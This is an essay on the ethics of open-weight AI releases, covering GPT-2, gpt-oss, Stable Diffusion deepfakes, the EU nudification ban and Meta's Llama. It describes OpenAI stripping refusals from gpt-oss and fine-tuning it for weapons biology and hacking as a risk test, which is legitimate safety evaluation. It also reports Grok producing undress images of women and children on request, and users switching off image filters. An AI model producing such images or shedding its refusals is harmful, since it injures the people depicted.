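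Many researchers thought OpenAI was overreacting or seeking publicity. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and journalists saw it before most scientists did. News outlets then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its work. Critics also pointed out that withholding the model would hinder universities more than governments or large companies, which could afford to train their own.

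OpenAI had admitted from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to gain time. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Leahy's restraint had therefore delayed the publication of a replica by a couple of months at most. If the release did harm, it was an example of the unilateralist's curse. Whether a laboratory may release something because others will do so anyway became a much larger question with Kimi K3 in 2026.

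OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, with its conclusions. In a study by Cornell researchers, 72 per cent of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. But the full model scored only slightly higher for credibility than the version already available, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but OpenAI did not consider it reliable enough to use alone. OpenAI had found people discussing misuse, mostly after the publicity in February, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

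This makes the original fears look exaggerated, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. OpenAI could read public forums but could not see what a skilled propaganda agency was doing in private, and it is hard to tell how much text on the internet came from a particular model. The critics may have been right about GPT-2 but wrong about staged release. In February, OpenAI did not yet know how people would use the model. The nine-month delay hindered researchers somewhat but did no grave harm, and OpenAI could still release the model in November if the fears proved unfounded, whereas it could not have taken back a model it had already released.

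### From GPT-3 to gpt-oss

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. When it announced this in June 2020, it said that it could respond to misuse more easily this way, that few people could run such a large model, and that the fees would pay for its research. In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing safety and competition. Sutskever told *The Verge* that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. OpenAI still released some smaller systems, such as the speech recognition model Whisper, but it did not publish the weights of another language model for several years.

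In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. In July he postponed the release of an open-weight model for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets people use and modify the models freely. Despite their name, the models are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because OpenAI did not publish the training data.

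Because users can change an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss would be in the hands of a capable, well-funded adversary. They made versions that did not refuse dangerous requests, trained them further to be as good as possible at weapons-relevant biology and breaking into computer systems, and then tested them in both fields.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and with those of the best open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, since an adversary could use those open-weight models instead. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

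The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3 in both fields, so OpenAI concluded that it too was below "High". In biology it did somewhat better than other open-weight models on some tests, but on most of them at least one existing model came close without special training. In hacking it did not advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI decided the release would add little risk. It had also removed some dangerous biological and chemical material from the training data, a precaution that Stallman's principles allow.

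This test was much more informative than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it only estimated what an adversary could do in August 2025, and people may later find better ways to adapt gpt-oss or connect it to better tools. The test also left out less dramatic harms, such as fraud.

Another weakness of the comparison with other open-weight models is that the baseline moves with each new release, and gpt-oss became part of it. Suppose a model that scored 80 on some test would give a novice serious help with a weapon, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Each developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than five points to what is already available. After six releases that each add five points, anyone can download a model that scores 80, although no developer added more than a small marginal risk.

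A fixed limit solves this problem, and OpenAI's "High" level was one. But OpenAI defined that level, chose the tests, played the adversary and judged the results. Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, reviewed the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI decided which to make. The American government at least had an independent board to advise it about the bird flu papers. OpenAI had also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the limit could change.

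Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and added safeguards that users could have removed if they had the weights. OpenAI was now doing roughly what Sutskever had proposed in 2016, publishing a model it considered safe enough and keeping the more capable one closed.

OpenAI also kept a form of staged release. In its 2026 principles, as quoted by Index.vn, it defends "iterative deployment", the idea that society needs to deal with each new level of AI capability in turn. GPT-2's staged release ended when OpenAI released the full model, but the later policy can introduce people to increasingly capable models without ever giving them the weights.

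### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity and turning a charity into a business. That March, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as evidence that Musk had never thought the mission required open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. It also disclosed that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

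The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW.

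Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still described the case as a defeat for him. Two of his companies have a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, over whether OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market.

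The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise. Even a ruling for Musk would have concerned obligations arising from how OpenAI was founded and funded. A laboratory that never promised anything would not have those obligations.

### Whether OpenAI ever had a duty to release

A duty may not cover a situation, or it may cover the situation but other reasons may outweigh it. A boat owner who promised to lend her neighbour her boat in safe weather owes the neighbour nothing during a storm. Someone who misses a promised meeting with a friend to take a stranger to hospital did have a duty to the friend, so he still owes her an explanation and should meet her another day if he can.

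OpenAI's promise to share was mostly like the boat owner's, since the original statement included the word "safely" and the charter warned that publication would decline. The private emails count for less, because what a promise requires depends on how its recipients could reasonably understand it, and someone who joined OpenAI for less money in 2016 had not read Sutskever's message to Musk. She might reasonably have thought that a laboratory called OpenAI was promising more than free access to a chatbot, but she could hardly have expected it to publish a model it thought likely to cause a disaster.

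So a duty that stops applying as models become more capable is not suspicious in itself. A pharmacist may have a duty to sell aspirin to anyone who asks but no duty to sell morphine. The principle that people should have medicines they can use safely explains both. The analogy holds for AI only if danger is really the reason for treating more capable models differently.

OpenAI's charter gave safety and security as reasons to publish less, but when the company withheld GPT-3 and details of GPT-4, it also cited revenue and competition. The need for money can sometimes excuse a laboratory for staying closed, particularly if it could not build its next model without the revenue. Still, people who were promised as much openness as safety allowed have grounds to complain if the laboratory stays closed for commercial reasons.

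If danger were the only reason to withhold a model, the duty to share it should return once stronger open-weight models are widely available, because releasing it would then add almost no risk. By August 2025 GPT-3 was five years old and much weaker than gpt-oss, yet OpenAI had not published its weights. A laboratory that believed it owed the public its models would have had little reason to withhold this one. The loss was small because few people would have wanted the weights for practical work, but historians and researchers studying how language models developed could have used them.

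Bostrom identified a drawback of conditional openness that remains even if the laboratory is sincere. A laboratory that shares its early work and later closes gets the near-term benefits of openness and avoids making the race closer near the end. But rivals have less reason to rush if they believe they will share in the benefits whoever wins, and they will believe this only if the leader cannot change its mind. Bostrom wrote that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI could make such a commitment without publishing dangerous weights, for example through a binding contract to distribute part of its profits. Such a contract would also be a better guarantee that OpenAI will share the benefits, which Brockman said it would do in all cases.

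## Stable Diffusion: harm to people who never agreed to the release

OpenAI also made DALL-E 2, a program that turns a written description into a picture. In 2022 people could use it only through OpenAI's service, which tried to block pictures of public figures. That August the start-up Stability AI released a similar model, Stable Diffusion, and let anyone download the weights. Artists and designers got a free tool, but other users made sexual pictures of real women and children, who had no say in the release and mostly gained nothing from it.

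### A free image generator

Researchers at the company Runway and LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI trained the model on its own computers. Stability AI gave the weights to researchers first and to the public on 22 August. Before the public release, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

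Stability AI's case for openness was mainly about access. People could run the model on a good home computer without a large budget or anyone's permission, and the company hoped it would make billions of people more creative. It also wanted other scientists to reproduce its work. These are reasons to think the release was good, but Stability AI did not say it owed the model to anyone. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

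Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two precautions the company took. A licence from the RAIL family made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The software also came with a filter that removed unwanted pictures, but users could adjust it, and people running the program at home could switch it off.

People saw the danger before the public release. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters and that the plan to release it was already controversial. People were also already making deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic.

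### What people built with it

Users soon fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw particular styles, objects and people, and shared their versions on websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 versions on Civitai alone. People have used image generators for animation, teaching, advertising and urban design.

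Hawkins and colleagues examined 10,991 versions of Stable Diffusion that people were downloading, and judged each one's purpose from its name and description. They found that 7.3 per cent imitated identifiable people and 3.7 per cent were openly sexual. Allowing for overlap, about nine in ten advertised neither purpose. The share that imitated identifiable people was higher, at 29 per cent, for Flux, an open-weight image model that another company released in August 2024. Across both models, 96 per cent of the versions that imitated someone depicted women.

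The study also searched Civitai for every model that its creator had tagged "celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A creator needed as few as 20 photographs to make such a model.

The 15 million downloads do not show how many sexual deepfakes people made, because one user may download fifty models and never use them, while another makes thousands of pictures with one. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on what creators wrote about their models. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one, but Civitai's rules gave creators a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The study also missed every model that people kept or traded privately.

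Counts of victims need the same care. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the female members. But they found manipulated pictures still online for only eight of them. Many of the others appeared on pages advertising "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, or in old search results for content that may never have existed.

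### Counting abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed, first investigated AI-generated ones in 2023. It found 20,254 AI images posted to a single dark web forum in one month, according to the World Childhood Foundation. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI generated child sexual abuse images* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 illegal.

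Later figures come from the IWF's ordinary work, in which analysts follow up reports from the public and search for material themselves. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the number of images for 2025, and its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the number of videos. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the latest count.

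| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Illegal AI images from one forum | 2,978 |
| 2024 | Realistic AI videos | 13 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI videos | 3,443 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI images | 4,586 |
| January to June 2026 | AI images | 6,310 |

These numbers moved in different directions in 2025. The combined total of 8,029 images and videos was 14 per cent higher than in 2024, which implies about 7,040 for 2024. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, so the number of still images apparently fell by about a third in 2025. Yet the number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491 in the same year, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report may lead to a single picture or to hundreds. The totals also partly reflect where analysts looked, and they exclude material that offenders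 keep on their own computers.

The figures are not a count of the children harmed, because some children appear in more than one picture. In 2025 AI images were about 1 per cent of the abuse images the IWF acted on, though analysts may miss some as the fakes become harder to tell from photographs. Children's own reports are closer to a count of victims. A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of pictures the children believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may not have involved AI.

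The IWF also does not break down its totals by the program that made each picture, so nobody can calculate Stable Diffusion's share. However, the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes offenders fine-tuning models on photographs of real victims. This is much easier when offenders have the weights on their own computers than when they use the server of a company that could see the photographs and call the police.

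### Whether the user's choice clears the developer

A man who uses Stable Diffusion to make a fake nude of a colleague chooses to do it, and he deserves most of the blame. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the chain of causation from the first person's act. On this view, the man, rather than Stability AI, caused the harm to his colleague.

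But Hart and Honoré make an exception for people who have a duty to guard against the second person. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court still made the decorator pay, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

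Unlike the decorator, who had an agreement with the householder, Stability AI had none with the women in the pictures. Still, most people think we owe strangers some care about what we hand to others. A shopkeeper wrongs a stranger by selling petrol to a customer who is shouting that he will burn down the stranger's house, but not by selling it to ordinary drivers, one of whom may eventually turn out to be an arsonist.

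Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit in another person's wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, even if their part makes no difference. Stability AI did not intend to take part in anyone's abuse, so it is not accountable under Kutz's principle, though it may still have been careless. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They consider how bad the wrong is, how much the person contributed and what the person knew or should have known.

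By those standards the people between Stability AI and the victim differ a great deal:

| | What they know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Some users will make such pictures | Limit what the model learns before release |
| Creator of a model of one woman | Who she is, and often what users want | Not make it, or ask her first |
| Hosting website | Thousands of such models are on its pages | Delete them and ban repeat uploaders |

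The creators and the websites have the weakest excuses. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, so banning a few people could have removed many of them. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, but the news site 404 Media later found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The developer's contribution to the harm depends on what people could already do. Photo editing had existed for decades, but it took practice. Suppose that 1,000 men want to make a fake nude of someone they know, and that 100 of them could do it with photo-editing software but 600 could with a free image generator. The release is responsible for at most 500 extra fakes, because 100 men could have made theirs anyway. This added harm is the marginal risk, and in this example it would be large.

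Stability AI could also have made misuse harder. It removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released only three months after the first version. Many users complained and kept the older models. In early 2025, people were still downloading version 1.5 more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. Filtering the data earlier would not have stopped everyone, because a determined user can fine-tune a filtered model on sexual images, as Hawkins and colleagues warn. But Stability AI could have done it at a modest cost before the first release, and afterward it could not change the copies people already had.

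In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the huge dataset from which Stable Diffusion's training images came, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. Stability AI was therefore responsible for failing to check its training data carefully enough, as well as for making it possible for others to misuse the model.

### What deepfake developers said about themselves

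In 2022 David Gray Widder and three colleagues published a study based on interviews with people building an open source deepfake program. Widder described the developers' attitudes in a podcast from the Open Source Initiative. They gave several reasons for thinking that misuse was largely beyond their control.

Widder found that programmers came to feel that they could not, or should not, influence what users did, partly because open source licences allow use for any purpose. But a licence limits only what its author can legally forbid. It does not oblige anyone to add a feature, write a tutorial or keep working on the program.

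They also thought deepfakes would improve no matter what they did. One compared technology to a steam engine that keeps getting "better, faster, and more powerful". Widder replies that technology improves because people work on it, and that open source projects are usually short of help. If a skilled volunteer leaves, the program may improve more slowly, sparing some people harm in the meantime. Both this benefit and the good that one volunteer does by staying are modest.

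Others said that tools are neutral, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Widder points out that a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. You can throw a gun like a Frisbee, but not well. A program that puts one person's face on another's body is equally suited to parody, film-making and fake pornography.

The developers knew that users could remove any block on pornography from open code. But one of them noticed that many users can't program, so a block would still be a "speed bump" for them. In the earlier example, a block that stopped only one in ten of the 600 men would spare 60 women. Widder thinks developers too often conclude that they needn't try to prevent misuse because they can't prevent all of it.

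Openness helps with some ethical problems. If a program leaks private data or treats one group unfairly, outsiders can find the fault in the code and repair it. Widder mentions a closed deepfake program that secretly used its customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which is harder to hide in open code. But a program that makes a convincing fake nude is working as designed, so outsiders have no bug to fix.

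### Small benefits to many, grave harm to a few

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an image generator gives 10 million people pictures worth 20 dollars to each, a total of 200 million dollars. People also use it to make fake nudes of 2,000 women, each of whom suffers harm she would not have accepted for less than 50,000 dollars. Their losses total 100 million dollars, so someone who adds up gains and losses would release it.

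Scanlon's best-known example supports the opposite conclusion. During a World Cup match, electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so no matter how many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. Similarly, no user's 20 dollars is comparable to what each of the 2,000 women loses.

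We let people drive although cars will kill a few pedestrians, and Hansson accepts that risk because pedestrians benefit from the roads too. But a man who downloads a model of an actress runs almost no risk that anyone will do the same to him. Women use image generators too, and some benefit a great deal, but nearly all the risk of sexual deepfakes falls on them.

A better objection is that some benefits are not small. An illustrator may earn a living with Stable Diffusion, and someone who cannot hold a pencil may use it to draw. They would have a serious complaint against a ban on image generators, but a much weaker one against a model that is bad at drawing naked people, since most of them would lose little. The women's objection is therefore strongest against the way Stability AI released the model, and it does not show that the company should have released nothing.

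### Closed generators and laws against misuse

Keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent this harm. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI ran the image generator on its own servers and could have blocked these requests from the start, but it restricted them only after an international outcry. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites.

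The episode is a good reason not to trust a company merely because its model is closed. For the victims, a careless company with a popular website may be worse than a file that only enthusiasts know how to use. But governments and Apple knew whom to pressure, and xAI could change the service for all its users, whereas nobody could have changed every copy of Stable Diffusion.

Defenders of open models also say that the law should punish people who make or share these pictures and leave the tools alone. We treat cameras this way, and it spares the illustrator. This approach works best when the police can identify the offender, as they often can when a schoolboy passes a picture around his class, and badly when the offender is anonymous or abroad. Punishment also comes after the victim's friends have seen the picture. Shultz and colleagues complain that European rules rely on victims to find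 and report the pictures, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small websites. British and American rules now require platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours, but this helps only once someone has noticed them.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has gone further and banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate pictures, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers selling, supplying and using such a system and requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

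The ban also covers AI systems that aren't advertised for nudification, which companies may not offer in Europe without adequate safeguards against such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can comply by refusing requests for it and watching for abuse. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but many of these websites operate from outside Europe and may ignore a fine.

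Copies that people run at home are harder to regulate. The AI Act exempts individuals from its rules for users when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who makes fake nudes at home for himself seems to escape the ban, even though it mentions use. National criminal law may still apply to him. The British government, by contrast, proposed in 2025 to make it a crime to possess an image generator made for producing child abuse images, so that the police could act on a copy they found on someone's computer.

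The ban could still affect whoever publishes the weights. The Act exempts much open source AI, but not systems it prohibits. However, it treats a model on its own as part of a system, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers weights posted alone on a hosting website. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

The ban's effect depends largely on whether a safeguard that users can remove counts as adequate. If it does, a developer can publish a model with a filter that takes a minute to switch off, and the ban will do little about home use. If it doesn't, the ban may keep many capable open-weight image models out of Europe, including ones that people mostly use for harmless pictures. A sensible middle course would be to judge safeguards by how much skill and effort it takes to remove them, which would favour leaving sexual images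 out of the training data over adding a filter afterwards. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). People have been saving copies of Stable Diffusion since 2022, and neither the ban nor the guidelines will delete them.

### Compensating the victims

Someone can owe compensation without having done wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker was right to do it, but still owes the owner for the furniture. If Stability AI was right to release its model because so many people would benefit, it may likewise owe something to the women harmed by the release.

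The hiker burned the furniture himself, however, while Stability AI only made it easier for others to do harm. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland found that when people decide who should compensate a victim, they treat enabling harm as different both from doing it and from merely allowing it. That is a finding about opinion, but the distinction seems reasonable. The man who made the picture should pay first. If he cannot be found or has no money, the developer should pay something.

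In the earlier example, charging each of the 10 million users 10 dollars would raise 100 million dollars, enough to give each of the 2,000 women 50,000 dollars. Each user would still be 10 dollars better off. If nobody pays, the women in effect subsidise other people's pictures. A developer who says the benefits of release outweigh the harms should therefore find it hard to object to sharing some of those benefits with the victims.

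Collecting the money would be difficult because a free model has no price to add a charge to, and a victim usually can't tell which model produced a picture. American courts faced the second problem with DES, a drug that caused cancer in the daughters of some women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's supreme court let them claim from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Developers of image models could pay into a fund similarly, perhaps in proportion to downloads. The rule would have to treat a student who publishes a model for free differently from a company that attracts investors by doing so. Stability AI announced $101 million in funding soon after the release.

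A developer cannot justify a release just by compensating the people it harms. No payment would make it acceptable to publish a model without precautions, knowing that people would use it to make abuse images of children. Many victims would also rather have the pictures removed than receive money. A developer cannot recall its weights, but it can pay people to find the pictures and get them removed, work now done largely by charities and the victims themselves.

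## Meta's Llama: open release as a check on concentrated power

Publishing Stable Diffusion's weights harmed people, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks keeping weights private can also harm people. He argues that if a few companies control the most powerful AI, they will have power over everyone else, including people who never use it. If he is right, open release protects third parties as well as endangering them.

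### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta let anyone download Llama 2 that July. On 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He expected Llama to repeat the success of Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by large computer companies.

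Zuckerberg first argued that Llama met the needs of software developers, who could fine-tune it without sending their data to another company and would not depend on a supplier that might change its prices or rules. He said running the largest Llama cost about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o.

He was also frank about Meta's own interests. Apple decides what apps may do on an iPhone, and he thought its rules had stopped Meta from offering some products. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* gives this experience as a main reason he supported open release. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival for AI too. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give a model away without losing its main income. Outsiders who improved Llama would also save Meta work.

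Zuckerberg promised that openness would spread the benefits of AI and ensure "that power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as TIME quoted him. He also thought open models would be safer, because outsiders could inspect them for accidental faults. If a criminal misused one, a government or company with more computing power could run the same model on a larger scale to stop him. Zuckerberg expected China's spies to steal closed models anyway, so he thought secrecy would mostly deprive universities and start-ups. But if theft is that easy, laboratories also have a reason to guard their weights better.

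### Meta's retreat and return

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that a large change in what models could do might make release unsafe, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

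Meta then kept its best new models closed for several months before publishing weights again:

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, but developers can connect their software to it |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under a standard permissive licence |
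| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with one good graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Meta gave it extra safety training because anyone could download it, and judged that it met the company's thresholds for release.

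Zuckerberg announced the return to openness in an essay on 10 August 2026. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This check is limited because he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.

### Open-washing

Critics accuse Meta of "open-washing", which means calling a product open to improve its reputation without giving people the freedoms the word implies. The Open Source Initiative said in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it. For example, a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The label can also bring legal advantages, since the EU's AI Act excuses open source models from some paperwork.

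The missing training data matters more than the 700 million limit, which affects a handful of Meta's largest rivals and no student or small business. Someone who worries about concentrated power might even welcome that limit. But without the data and the code that prepared it, outsiders can adapt Llama but would struggle to build its successor, so they depend on Meta to keep releasing models. People who had built products on Llama 4 found this out when Meta published no general-purpose successor for 16 months.

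Meta now accurately describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight". Its licence has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, which let "many developers" use the model for free, so presumably some developers cannot use it for free.

### Why concentrated power is a threat

Neither the letter nor the essay says outright that other laboratories have a duty to publish their weights, but one can build an argument for such a duty from them:

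- If a few people control powerful AI, they threaten everyone else's freedom.
- Open release prevents this.
- Anyone who can prevent such a threat must do so.
- Therefore laboratories with powerful AI must release it openly.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg supports the claim about freedom with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He says the same of businesses, and he doubts that anyone with such an advantage would use it kindly for long.

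Concentrated power over AI is dangerous even if the people who hold it are kind. Suppose three companies sell the only capable AI, and a trade union uses one company's model to prepare for pay talks. That company could read the union's plans or close its account, so the union has to stay on good terms with it even if the company never does either. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their life at will, just as a slave is unfree even under a gentle master. Stallman objects to proprietary software for much the same reason.

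However, having few suppliers does not always lead to domination. Most towns have one water company, but people don't fear it because the law forbids it to cut off customers for their politics. Similar laws could protect the union even if no weights were released. Seger mentions a related argument in a Carnegie Council podcast, that if a model is extremely dangerous, it may be better for three or four companies to control it, since a government can watch a few companies more easily than thousands. She is not persuaded, but thinks it is the best case for corporate control.

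Elizabeth Seger, who studies AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. That argument is strongest where the law offers no protection because the government is the threat.

### Models that dissidents can use in private

Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has until dawn to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to an American company, where a government could demand them or a spy could steal them. If she downloads a model and runs it on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts, which excludes many people living under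 dictatorships.

Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists use AI over the past year. The activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to send messages when the government shuts down the internet. These are persuasive examples of what AI can do for activists, but they don't show how often the activists needed a local model. Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

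His argument supports releasing some models much more than others. Running Muse Spark Open on a desk takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with about a terabyte of memory between them, which a dissident is unlikely to own. She could rent access from a company that hosts the model, but then her questions would again go to a company. Muse Glimmer is much more useful to her. She needs a model that is good enough and small enough to run herself, and such a model may be far less dangerous than a laboratory's best.

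A closed service might one day protect her privacy too. Zuckerberg wants AI assistants to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people ask, as with encrypted messages on WhatsApp. She would still have to trust the company's engineering, and her government could block the service. A downloaded model works without a connection and nobody can withdraw it, but police who seize her laptop may find everything she wrote.

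So she has a strong claim that somebody should make such models available, but she may have no claim against a particular laboratory, because she can already choose among several. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Some Chinese models avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, so a dissident has good reason to want models from elsewhere too.

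### What stays in a few hands

David Gray Widder, who interviewed the deepfake developers, wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature* with Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West on whether open AI spreads power. They accept that it lets people inspect, reuse and adapt models. But building and running large models takes chips, data, a lot of human labour and a way to reach customers, and a few companies control most of these. Nvidia dominates the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power. A start-up that builds a popular product on Llama still pays one of these companies every month.

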